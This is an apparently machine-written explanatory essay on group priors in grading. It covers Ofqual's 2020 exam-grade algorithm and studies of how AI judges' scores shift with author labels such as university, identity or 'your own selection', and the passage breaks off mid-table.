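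Frederick Schauer defended using group membership as evidence in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. He argued that supposedly individual evidence depends on generalisations too. A court believes an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are usually right, and an examiner trusts a rubric because essays with the features it lists are usually good. On this view, an essay's structure and its author's school differ only in how reliable they are as evidence. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that if treating people as individuals means considering all the relevant information about them, then ignoring their group when it is relevant fails to treat them as individuals. Ignoring a reliable prior also harms people, such as an author whose paper a conference rejects because a referee overrated a weaker one.

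Schauer is right that all evidence involves some generalisation, but some evidence is still more suitable than other evidence for a mark. An author can improve an essay's structure by writing better, but not their school's record. The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle, because both would give the group little weight after a careful reading, as even the formula does. They disagree when the reading is poor, but an AI evaluator can often fix that by reading again, so the group prior is easiest to defend when there is nothing to read.

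### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams in England because of the pandemic and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to those of earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, explained how it produced them in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Its main stated aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, which is a prediction task. Ofqual used a statistical model, not an AI system, but the case shows what happens when a grader relies on the group at national scale.

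Schools sent in a proposed grade for every student in every subject and ranked the students in order. In larger classes the model used the ranking but ignored the proposed grades. It worked out how many students should get each grade from the school's own past results:

predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent students who achieved a given grade or better. Based on national patterns, q is the share predicted for this year's students from their results in previous exams, and p is the same prediction for the earlier students. The difference between q and p raises the school's prediction if this year's students look stronger than the earlier ones, and lowers it if they look weaker. The model scaled that correction by r, the proportion of students whose earlier results were on record.

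In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's recent students had achieved a B or better. With q at 43.7%, p at 38.3% and r at 0.89, the prediction for 2020 was 47.5%. The school had 35 students, so before a final adjustment to keep national results in line, the top 17 in the ranking received at least a B and the 18th received a C. Students' work could affect their rank but not the number of Bs. Teachers provided all the within-group information, while the between-group information came entirely from past results.

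Ofqual had good reasons to distrust the proposed grades. They would have raised the share of A levels (the exams most English students take before university) graded A or A* from 25.2% to 37.7% in one year. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out. Teachers' rankings were more trustworthy. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, even though about a third of the estimates were too high.

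The model's predictions were unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' judgments there. It considered setting that weight at 6 / (H + 6), where H is the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, an average that leans towards the smaller number. It adopted a simpler rule instead, under which the weight was 100% when H was below 5 and fell steadily to zero at 15.

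| Class size measure H | Teachers' weight under the formula Ofqual considered | Teachers' weight under the rule it adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 38% | 50% |
| 15 | 29% | 0% |
| 30 | 17% | 0% |

The formula that Ofqual rejected works much like Kelley's. It gives more weight to the school's record as the class grows and the record becomes more reliable, but it always gives some weight to the teachers' proposed grades. Ofqual objected that the results of fairly large classes would still differ noticeably from the statistical prediction, which would let some schools benefit from generous teachers. The rule it chose prevented this in larger classes by ignoring the proposed grades entirely, including those that were correct.

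When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it predicted the exact grade for 68% of history students, 61% of mathematics students, 50% of French students and 27% of Italian students. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, it came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking has a similar error rate. But Ofqual assumed in its tests that the rankings were correct, and in 2020 teachers had to produce them without an exam. Also, unlike an examiner who misjudges what a student wrote, the model could lower a grade because of how other students had done in earlier years.

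That is most obvious for a strong student at a school with weak results. If nobody there had recently earned an A* in a subject, c was zero, and the model predicted no A* unless the new class came in with better results than previous classes. Improving schools had a similar problem. Ofqual decided not to project their progress forward because, in an earlier study, only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national trend two years running. That made the predictions steadier overall, but the few schools that were improving got an outdated average.

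The process lowered 39% of the 718,276 A-level grades from what teachers had proposed, about 25,000 of them by two grades or more, and raised 2%. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. The special rule for small classes probably explains part of that difference, since independent schools tend to have smaller classes. State comprehensive schools gained only 2 percentage points, but they started from a lower share, so their proportional rise was nearly as large as that of independent schools.

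Ofqual's report found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. Even if that is correct, the process could still have harmed strong students at weak schools, because a group's average barely changes when its able students lose about as much as its weaker students gain.

Four days before the results came out, Ofqual's chair was still defending the method in *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year* (Taylor, 2020). He expected the vast majority of grades to be within one grade of the teachers' proposals, and 96.4% of A-level grades were. On 17 August, after a public outcry, he announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) that students would get the grades their teachers had submitted, or their calculated grades where those were higher. A day later, the education secretary explained in *2020 Statement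 on GCSE and A-Level Results* (Williamson, 2020) that the process had produced "more inconsistency and unfairness than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process".

After the reversal, a school's record could no longer lower a student's grade, but generous teachers' grades were no longer corrected either. Because each student kept the higher of two grades, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or A*, one and a half times as many as in 2019. Students with strict teachers got no such boost unless the model had raised their grades.

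## How do learned evaluators pick up group assumptions?

An AI evaluator's group prior forms during training, and nobody decides how much weight it gets, whereas Ofqual's statisticians chose how much weight to give a school's record and published the formula. The evaluator's prior can affect a score whenever something in the input suggests who the author is.

### How a cue reaches the evaluator

The most direct cue is a stated label, such as a university on the title page or a note that a particular AI model wrote the answer. A name is less direct, because it matters only if the evaluator associates it with a sex, an ethnicity or a country. A developer can delete both without changing the work being graded.

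Dialect is harder to remove. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared ratings of texts in African American and standard American English. All 19 models rated the African American English texts lower on professional tone and on how educated the writer seemed, and 16 rated the speakers as less intelligent. Names produced no such uniform pattern. The intelligence ratings are guesses about the person, while the tone ratings might partly describe how readers usually react to a dialect.

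Models make similar guesses in other languages. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that most of the models it tested rated speakers of Straattaal in line with stereotypes, especially about social class. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with words from many immigrant languages. A student's writing may also reveal their first language to a grader.

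An evaluator might also link a published text to its author without any label. This could have affected Popov's experiment. If Argon's training data included Popov's book, the name Chen on the file would have conflicted with what Argon had learned about its author. That is speculation, but a label swap on a published text can't rule it out.

LLM judges also tend to prefer their own writing. A judge may do this without identifying the author, for example by giving higher scores to text it finds more predictable.

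Different cues to the same group can have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested seven or eight ways of signalling race or gender. When the model OLMo-2 handled legal questions, the ratio of outcomes for Black people to those for white people ranged from 0.984 to 1.063 depending on the cue, so an auditor who tried only one cue could have reported a bias in either direction.

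### Why fair labels still produce a group prior

Training can create a group prior even if every label is correct. Take the two groups of papers from the previous section, with average qualities of 6 and 5 and a spread of 1 within each group. Suppose a developer trains a grader on the papers' true quality, and the grader's reading of each paper has an error of 1.

At first the grader might report its reading unchanged, which is right on average for both groups. Training then pulls every score towards the overall average of 5.5. Without group information, the grader does best by keeping about 56% of each reading's distance from that average.

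That creates a new error. Papers from the stronger group now score 0.22 too low on average, and papers from the weaker group 0.22 too high. Since the group predicts the error, training can reduce it further by giving weight to anything that reveals the group. The grader ends up with

score = 2.5 + 0.5 × reading + 0.5 × G

where G is 1 for the stronger group and 0 for the weaker one. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.56 and then to 0.50. The result is Kelley's equation, although nobody programmed it.

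The group weight comes from errors in the grader's own reading. Random errors in the labels make no difference on average.

Some papers are harder to judge than others. Suppose the reading error is 1 for half of them and 0.25 for the rest, and the grader learns a single weight for all. The gap between groups is then 0.35 points. The gap that would minimise error is 0.50 points on the hard papers and 0.06 on the easy ones, so the grader's gap is too small for the hard papers and about six times the best value for the easy ones.

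Deleting the group label does not remove the incentive either. If a stylistic habit matches the author's group 90% of the time, a grader trained without the label will use that habit instead, and the gap falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. Authors from the stronger group who write in the other group's style will also lose marks.

This argument applies most directly to automated graders. Reward models learn from choices between answers and minimise a different measure of error, but training creates the same incentive when they compare answers from different groups. The argument applies only loosely to LLM judges, because they may not have been trained to predict quality.

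### Biased labels and pretraining

A grader trained on biased labels also learns the bias. Suppose the human markers took 0.3 points off every paper from the weaker group. The table shows the gap that training would then produce between two papers with the same reading.

| Grader's reading error | Gap with fair labels | Gap with biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
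| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Improving the grader's reading shrinks the part of the gap that comes from uncertainty, but not the 0.3 that comes from the markers. Testing the grader on more papers marked by the same people would not reveal the problem, because the grader would predict their marks accurately.

LLM judges get many of their associations from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Knowing who is writing helps with those predictions. Some of what models learn about groups is true. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave models a demographic profile and asked them to predict how people in that group had answered a question. Of 11 models that had only been pretrained, 10 chose the group's most common answer more often with the profile than without it, though the average improvement was only about three percentage points.

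Models can also exaggerate group differences. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini predicted how members of various social groups would interpret things. A simple classifier identified the group from these predictions with up to 99.9% accuracy on questions about personality. Real people's answers were far harder to sort by group. When the model answered as an individual persona instead, the classifier mostly did no better than chance.

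If a judge used the same exaggerated picture to score papers, it would underestimate the variation within each group. The τ in Kelley's equation would then be too small, and the judge would give too little weight to the paper itself. This could happen even if the judge had the group averages right.

### When later training overcorrects

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to make them less prejudiced, and this can overcorrect a bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed a model through three stages of this further training. When the prompt did not specify a worker's gender, the odds that the model made the worker a woman rose to 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. By then the model overstated women's share of the workforce in all but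 the most male-dominated occupations. These stages taught the model many things besides fairness, so the result does not show that fairness training alone caused the change.

Stereotyped associations can persist even when overall representation changes. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that models portrayed more women overall, but their ranking of occupations by share of women still largely matched human stereotypes.

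The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), 22 models chose between CVs with male and female names. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, and Rozado reports that the models favoured women across all 70 professions. But the models in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) recommended salaries about $2,408 higher for men with the same qualifications. A correction that affects hiring choices evidently does not necessarily carry over to pay.

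Telling a model to be neutral does not necessarily help either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and found a preference for women in all four roles, from secretary to finance manager. An instruction to ignore gender did not significantly reduce this preference.

Some models respond to an identity by refusing to judge. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models how much to trust a report from a person whose identity was stated in the prompt. One model, Luna, refused very often for both Black and Indigenous people, but it gave identity as the reason in 65% of its responses about Black people and only 3% of those about Indigenous people. Its caution may therefore depend more on particular words than on a general rule about fairness.

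### What happens inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of such cues in the judge's internal calculations. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, collected an AI model's answer to each, and made favourable and unfavourable versions of every answer using seven kinds of cue. Two of these, the answer's source (prestige) and the author's social identity, were group cues. The others concerned earlier reviewers' opinions, citations, length, tone, and whether anyone had revised the answer. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

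All seven judges gave lower scores to answers with unfavourable cues. The average drop across the seven kinds of cue ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while favourable cues had much smaller effects. Xu and colleagues break down the results by cue for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B. The prestige and social-identity cues left the answer itself unchanged.

| Example of cue | Average score | Change | Range across benchmarks |
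|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.84 | – | – |
| "GPT-4:" before the answer | 5.85 | +0.01 | −0.11 to +0.13 |
| "GPT-2:" before the answer | 5.46 | −0.38 | −0.55 to −0.18 |
| "provided by an LGBTQ+ advocate" | 5.65 | −0.19 | −0.50 to +0.02 |
| "provided by a known extremist" | 4.90 | −0.94 | −2.03 to −0.55 |

The judge could assess the answer directly, so it didn't need to rely on the GPT-2 label, although a low expectation of GPT-2's answers is reasonable because it is a weak model from 2019. The GPT-4 label may have made no difference because the judge already graded unlabelled answers as if they came from a capable model.

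The researchers intended the "advocate" label to be favourable, but it lowered scores. Both identity labels did the most harm on two benchmarks about social reasoning and stereotypes.

To check whether people would react the same way, Xu and colleagues showed three graduate students 250 pairs of identical answers, with an identity label on one answer in each pair. The students rated the labelled answers at 2.98 on average, where 3 meant equal quality. But they could see that the two answers were identical, whereas the judge saw one at a time. The researchers did not run this check for prestige. The large drop for "extremist" may not apply to labels for nationality or ethnicity, because "extremist" describes a person's reputation and views.

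Xu and colleagues then examined the hidden states of three of the judges. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers at each. For each kind of cue, they took the cases where the label had changed the score by at least two points and subtracted the plain answer's hidden state from the labelled answer's. The differences followed a few common directions. For social identity cues, five directions accounted for 87% of the variation.

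To find out whether a direction could change scores, they added it to the hidden state while the judge was reading a plain answer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

where α sets the strength. Adding the social-identity direction shifted Llama's scores by 2.65 points, although the text contained no label. Random directions of the same strength shifted them by 0.28 on average. Directions taken from other cues shifted them by 1.04, which suggests that the cues share part of their effect. The researchers had searched for the strength that moved scores most without producing invalid scores or scrambling their order too much. The 2.65 points are therefore not an estimate of what a real label does, which was 1.45 by the same measure.

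Xu and colleagues tested subtracting a direction for bad reviews, missing citations and lack of revision. This removed about half of the distortion in scores in cases they had not used to find the direction. They did not try subtraction for social identity, and they did not steer the judge with a prestige direction at all, so the evidence on prestige is limited to the changes in scores.

They also used the hidden states to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to train the predictor, its AUC was 0.82. Given one answer whose score fell by that much and one whose score did not, it would correctly identify which was which 82% of the time. GPT-4o mini, working from the text alone, had an AUC of about 0.63. The comparison favours the predictor because it was trained on examples of this judge's failures and GPT-4o mini had seen none. The comparison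 also combines all the cues, so it doesn't show how well the method detects group cues in particular.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the internals of only three medium-sized open models, and that the method needs access to hidden states, which companies rarely give users of commercial models. They found their directions only from cases where a cue had clearly changed the score. They claim only that adding a direction is enough to change scores, so a judge might normally reach a biased score some other way. They did not test which stage of training created the directions.

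### Do models use base rates consistently?

If a judge has a stable group prior, it should show up whenever the text offers no other evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, use this to measure the prior. They work with log-odds, where Bayes' rule becomes a simple sum:

log-odds of an answer = prior log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise

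When prompts contain no evidence about the answer, averaging a model's answers over many of them shows its prior. Cheng and colleagues first showed three small models random strings of letters and asked how many places each string had been shifted along the alphabet. No answer was better than any other, but Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a shift of three, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses that shift.

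They then used questions about people from different social groups that did not give enough information to answer. A model could choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown". The standard bias score for such questions is in effect the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite ones. A model that answers 55% stereotyped, 35% opposite and 10% unknown scores 0.2, and so does one that answers 20% stereotyped and 80% unknown. The score therefore does not distinguish a model that guesses far too often from one that rarely guesses but always follows the stereotype when it does.

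On disability questions, Gemma 3 4B seldom chose "unknown" and split its answers between the other two options. On religion questions, it mostly chose "unknown" but otherwise tended to choose the stereotyped answer. Its bias scores for the two topics were similar. An auditor would need to know which fault a judge has, because training it to express uncertainty might fix one and barely affect the other. Cheng and colleagues tested the method only on questions that gave no evidence, so it does not show how much weight a model gives to evidence.

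The prior may also change with the wording of the prompt. *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose pronouns before and after adding a little context that should have made no difference. With the added context, the link between the models' choices and gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the gender of a pronoun for someone unrelated began to affect those choices. A prior measured with one set of prompts may therefore not predict well how a judge will treat a real essay.

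How much models rely on gender, compared with people, also varies by profession. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an experiment that Cao et al. (2018) had run on people. In one scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Claude's median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was about 67%. GPT-4o's was about 73%, similar to people's. For a pilot and a flight attendant, both models were more confident than people that the man was the pilot.

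Agreement with people doesn't prove accuracy, and both hospital estimates look too low. If 60% of doctors are men and 87% of nurses are women, as is roughly true in the United States, the chance that the man is the doctor is about 91%. The models' answers are closer to the share of doctors who are men, as if the nurse's gender had been left out of the calculation.

When the models learned that one of the two had performed surgery, they became almost certain that this person was the doctor, whether it was the man or the woman. They nearly always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, so the evidence far outweighed the prior. The order of the questions also affected their estimates. Claude's estimate was exactly 100% in all 210 sessions that began by asking how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median was 95% when that question came last.

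Vitali and Banaji then described a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, both models gave harsh ratings, with a median of 1 for Claude and 2 for GPT-4o, while people's medians were 3 to 4. People's ratings were more lenient when the statement was about butchers or construction workers, but the models' ratings were not.

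Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender in their estimates about the pilot. But if no nurse performs surgery, a man and a woman who have both done so are equally certain to be doctors. So the statement was inaccurate by the models' own figures, and their low accuracy ratings were consistent with their reasoning. It is harder to explain why they also rated it so unfair. Either way, a judge's low ratings of group reasoning are poor evidence that its own scores are free of it.

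Models can use group rates sensibly in simple cases. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), they favoured the group with the higher success rate in seven of eight tests when they had the same amount of evidence about each group. But they made mistakes when they had more evidence about one group than the other, as is usual with minorities.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models, and newer ones may do better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5 broke the rules of probability in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Reasoning before answering may also matter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models from several companies and years failed to update their estimates accurately when they answered without reasoning. Many judges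 work under similar conditions because they are told to give only a score.

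## Does the named author change the score of an unchanged text?

Replacing the name or university at the top of an otherwise unchanged text usually changes an AI judge's score very little, and often not at all. Blunter labels such as "uneducated" can have much larger effects, and the same label can raise one text's score and lower another's. Most of the evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced.

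### Universities on machine-learning papers

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Each prompt contained the whole paper and one invented author from one of sixteen universities, eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked. Every university appeared with a man's name and with a woman's, so each paper had 16 versions from highly ranked universities and 16 from lower-ranked ones. Comparing every version in one group with every version in the other gives 256 comparisons per paper.

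The researchers recorded each rating in two forms. The hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it always chooses its most probable output. The soft rating also takes account of the numbers the model might have given instead:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A soft rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. Suppose a model gives a paper from MIT a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. For the same paper from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, the chances are 72% and 28%. The hard rating is the most likely one, which is 6 for both, so the comparison is a tie. The soft ratings are 6.30 and 6.28, so MIT wins.

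The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each group of universities won for accepted papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report soft ratings only for the seven open models.

| Model | Hard: higher-ranked wins | Hard: lower-ranked wins | Soft: higher-ranked wins | Soft: lower-ranked wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 68.6 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 27.7 |
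| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 | 9.5 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 49.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | – | – |

The hard rating stayed the same in 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether the conference had accepted the paper. When the rating changed, all nine models favoured the higher-ranked university more often than the lower-ranked one.

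Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the soft ratings as a sign of hidden bias, which later training may mask without removing. However, they round soft ratings to two decimal places, so a win can be as small as a hundredth of a point. Ministral's 68.6% shows that a better university usually raises the rating, but not by how much. Even a tiny increase might matter to a conference that ranked papers by their soft ratings.

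Some of the changes probably have little to do with prestige. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B changed its hard rating in 23% of the university comparisons, but it also did so in 22% of comparisons between a man and a woman at MIT, where neither sex had a clear advantage, so it seems to react to almost any edit. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a more convincing case of bias, because it treated men and women at MIT about equally but favored higher-ranked universities more than three times as often as lower-ranked ones.

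The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the university's rank from the effect of the author's apparent nationality. The researchers matched names to each university's country, so a swap between universities in different countries changed both.

Small differences in score can still change the decision on a borderline paper. QwQ 32B rated 21.4% of the rejected papers as good enough to accept when the named author came from a higher-ranked university, and 17.5% when the author came from a lower-ranked one. It turned down 3.2% of the accepted papers with the higher-ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one. With 126 papers in each group, the differences are about five rejected papers and six accepted ones.

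The author's own record mattered more than the university. Each model gave a higher rating to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none in at least 20% of comparisons, and rarely did the reverse. Most models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates. A publication record describes one person, so it probably predicts the quality of their next paper better than their university does, but it is not evidence about the paper under review. Gender had smaller and less consistent effects. Mistral Small, for example, favoured women, especially at Gondar.

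Some of the written reviews explicitly mentioned the author's university. Gemini listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos among its minor concerns, because it might mean limited resources. Another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". In a few cases a little-known university helped the author, because the model guessed that this was a first paper and judged it more leniently.

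### Does a less prestigious university lead to rejection?

*Prestige over merit* isolates prestige better because its researchers assigned names independently of universities and compared two elite American universities with two less prestigious ones nearby. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. With 40 names, four universities, 50 repetitions and five questions for each article, this produced 400,000 responses. Versions without an author added another 2,500.

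In the August 2026 version, naming a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The scale ends at 100, so the loss is at most about one point. The share of reviews that recommended rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Desk rejections, in which an editor turns down a paper without sending it to reviewers, hardly changed.

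In September 2025, the researchers had instead reported a strong and consistent bias that showed up mainly in rejections, especially in biology, and described the differences in quality scores as modest. The newer version corrects for the number of tests they ran. With 65 separate tests by field, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96% even if the labels have no effect.

After that correction, editor scores are still lower in the physical, biological and social sciences, but no field shows a reliable effect of prestige on rejections. The biology result is no longer significant even before the correction (p = 0.062). The researchers now call the effects on rejections smaller and mostly fragile, and their estimate of the drop in the editor's score has shrunk from 1.6% to 1.0%.

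One result about rejections still holds. Relative to men, women's rate of recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at the elite ones. Gender and race alone changed quality scores by 0.3% or less.

The rejection rate was unlikely to change much in this experiment because *PNAS* had already published all ten articles. The 10% desk-rejection rate came entirely from the three biology articles. That pattern would result if the model nearly always rejected one article and never rejected the other nine. The researchers expect labels to matter more for weaker, unpublished papers.

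The researchers also argue that any effect of prestige here is a bias, because the text is identical and so the university adds no information about it. That is true for the researchers, who assigned the universities at random, but the judge has no information about the assignment and is given only one version at a time. If the judge's reading of the paper were slightly noisy, Kelley's formula would allow it a small gap, such as one of 1%.

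To test a model's assumptions about the authors themselves, the researchers had GPT-4.1 nano invent 8,000 CVs, five for each combination of name, university and field. The CVs for authors at less prestigious universities listed about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations than those for authors at elite ones. They were also much less likely to include tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with 53.7% of male and 40.8% of female full-time teaching staff nationally.

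Those differences in expectations about people are large, yet the scores for their papers barely changed. A judge's assumptions about an author's career may be strong and still have little effect on the score once the judge has the paper. The comparison is loose, though, because different models wrote the CVs and reviewed the papers.

### Famous economists and a Nobel laureate

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) combined 30 economics papers, three of them written by AI, with 30 names and various universities. The names included leading economists, lower-ranked ones and invented people. GPT-4o mini evaluated each of the 9,030 resulting submissions three times. Papers attributed to famous economists, to men or to elite universities scored about 2–3% higher than papers with no named author.

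Part of that premium may be justified, because for some questions the model had to predict a paper's chances at a top journal or the author's prospects of tenure, and a famous name probably improves both.

A revised version of the study, by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), tested the effect of author labels with four models and 8,910 evaluations. Its abstract reports the same preference for top male economists and elite institutions in GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. The abstract does not list Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the introduction reports that all four models favoured prominent institutions. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) also found systematic bias when they attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts.

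Human reviewers can be far more sensitive to a name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huber and colleagues (2022) approached 3,300 potential reviewers about a finance paper. A Nobel laureate had written it with a little-known junior researcher, so the experimenters could truthfully name either one. Among reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

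The odds of a recommended rejection were therefore about 6.5 times as high under the junior author's name as under the laureate's. In *Prestige over merit*, they were only about 1.08 times as high for a less prestigious university as for a more prestigious one. Comparing odds partly adjusts for the very different rejection rates in the two experiments, but it doesn't adjust for a Nobel prize being a much stronger signal than a university.

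*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's acceptance rates for abstracts from more and less prestigious institutions differed by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points in earlier reports on human reviewers.

The transplantation study's own experiment found no affiliation bias. Five open models assigned 200 published papers to one of four journal tiers, once without an affiliation, once with the US National Institutes of Health and once with the lower-ranked Walter Reed Army Institute. The link between affiliation and tier was negligible for every model, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of about 0.10 at most.

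This null result doesn't rule out a small bias, because the experiment was insensitive. The models chose the right tier for only 25% to 35% of papers, when guessing would get 25% right, and they put most papers in the middle two tiers. Walter Reed is also a well-known research institute, so the contrast in prestige may have been slight. The statistical test treated the three ratings of each paper as unrelated, which lost much of the benefit of rating the same paper under different labels. One model, Qwen 2.5, put 71 papers in the top two tiers under the prestigious affiliation and 61 under the other, though that difference might be chance.

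### Labels that judges don't mention

Labels can also give an author's nationality, education or age directly. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested nationality labels with 192,000 assessments from language models and found a bias against sources labelled as Chinese, as Popov notes.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six older judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt described each text's supposed author, such as an educated person for the first story and an uneducated person for the second. The researchers then swapped the descriptions and asked the judge to choose again.

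They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but their tables give a net shift, which is how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has one label than when it has the other. If a judge picks the first story in 70% of pairs when its author is "educated" and in 35% when its author is "uneducated", the net shift is 35 points. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's written explanations that mention the label. The table gives the results for stories.

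| Judge | Shift towards "educated" | Explanations that mention education | Shift towards "human" over "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5% | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% | 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5% | 11 |

These effects are much larger than those of universities on papers, perhaps partly because of the format. A judge choosing between two similar stories can use the label as a tie-breaker, and seeing both labels side by side makes the contrast obvious. The judges also preferred texts attributed to older authors, by as much as 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on stories.

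Across all the labels, the average shift was about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers. Kelley's formula would predict a larger shift on stories if the judges found them harder to assess, because it gives the group's average more weight when the reading of an individual text is noisier. But it would justify a shift of 74 points only if the judge could hardly tell the stories apart.

The judges seldom mentioned the labels in their explanations. On stories, none of them mentioned an author's age, and at most 1.5% of their explanations mentioned whether the author was a human or an AI. This is partly because the prompt asked for a brief reason why the chosen text was better, based on correctness and clarity. Even so, an auditor who relied on the explanations would miss most of the effect.

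Mentioning the author's label in an explanation doesn't prove that the label changed the verdict. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping "Black" and "white" shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

Gender labels produced shifts ranging from 6 points towards women to 4 points towards men. Ethnicity labels had similarly small and mixed effects. These are net figures, so the labels may still have affected verdicts on particular texts. If a label changed ten verdicts in the named author's favour and ten others against, the reported shift would be zero.

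### "Your own selection"

AI models are also authors, and a judge may treat its own work differently from that of other models. This is hard to test with ordinary text, because a judge that scores its own text highly may like the style or may simply write well. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

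Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher average scores. That preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one of its own and one by another model. The judge scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

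| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

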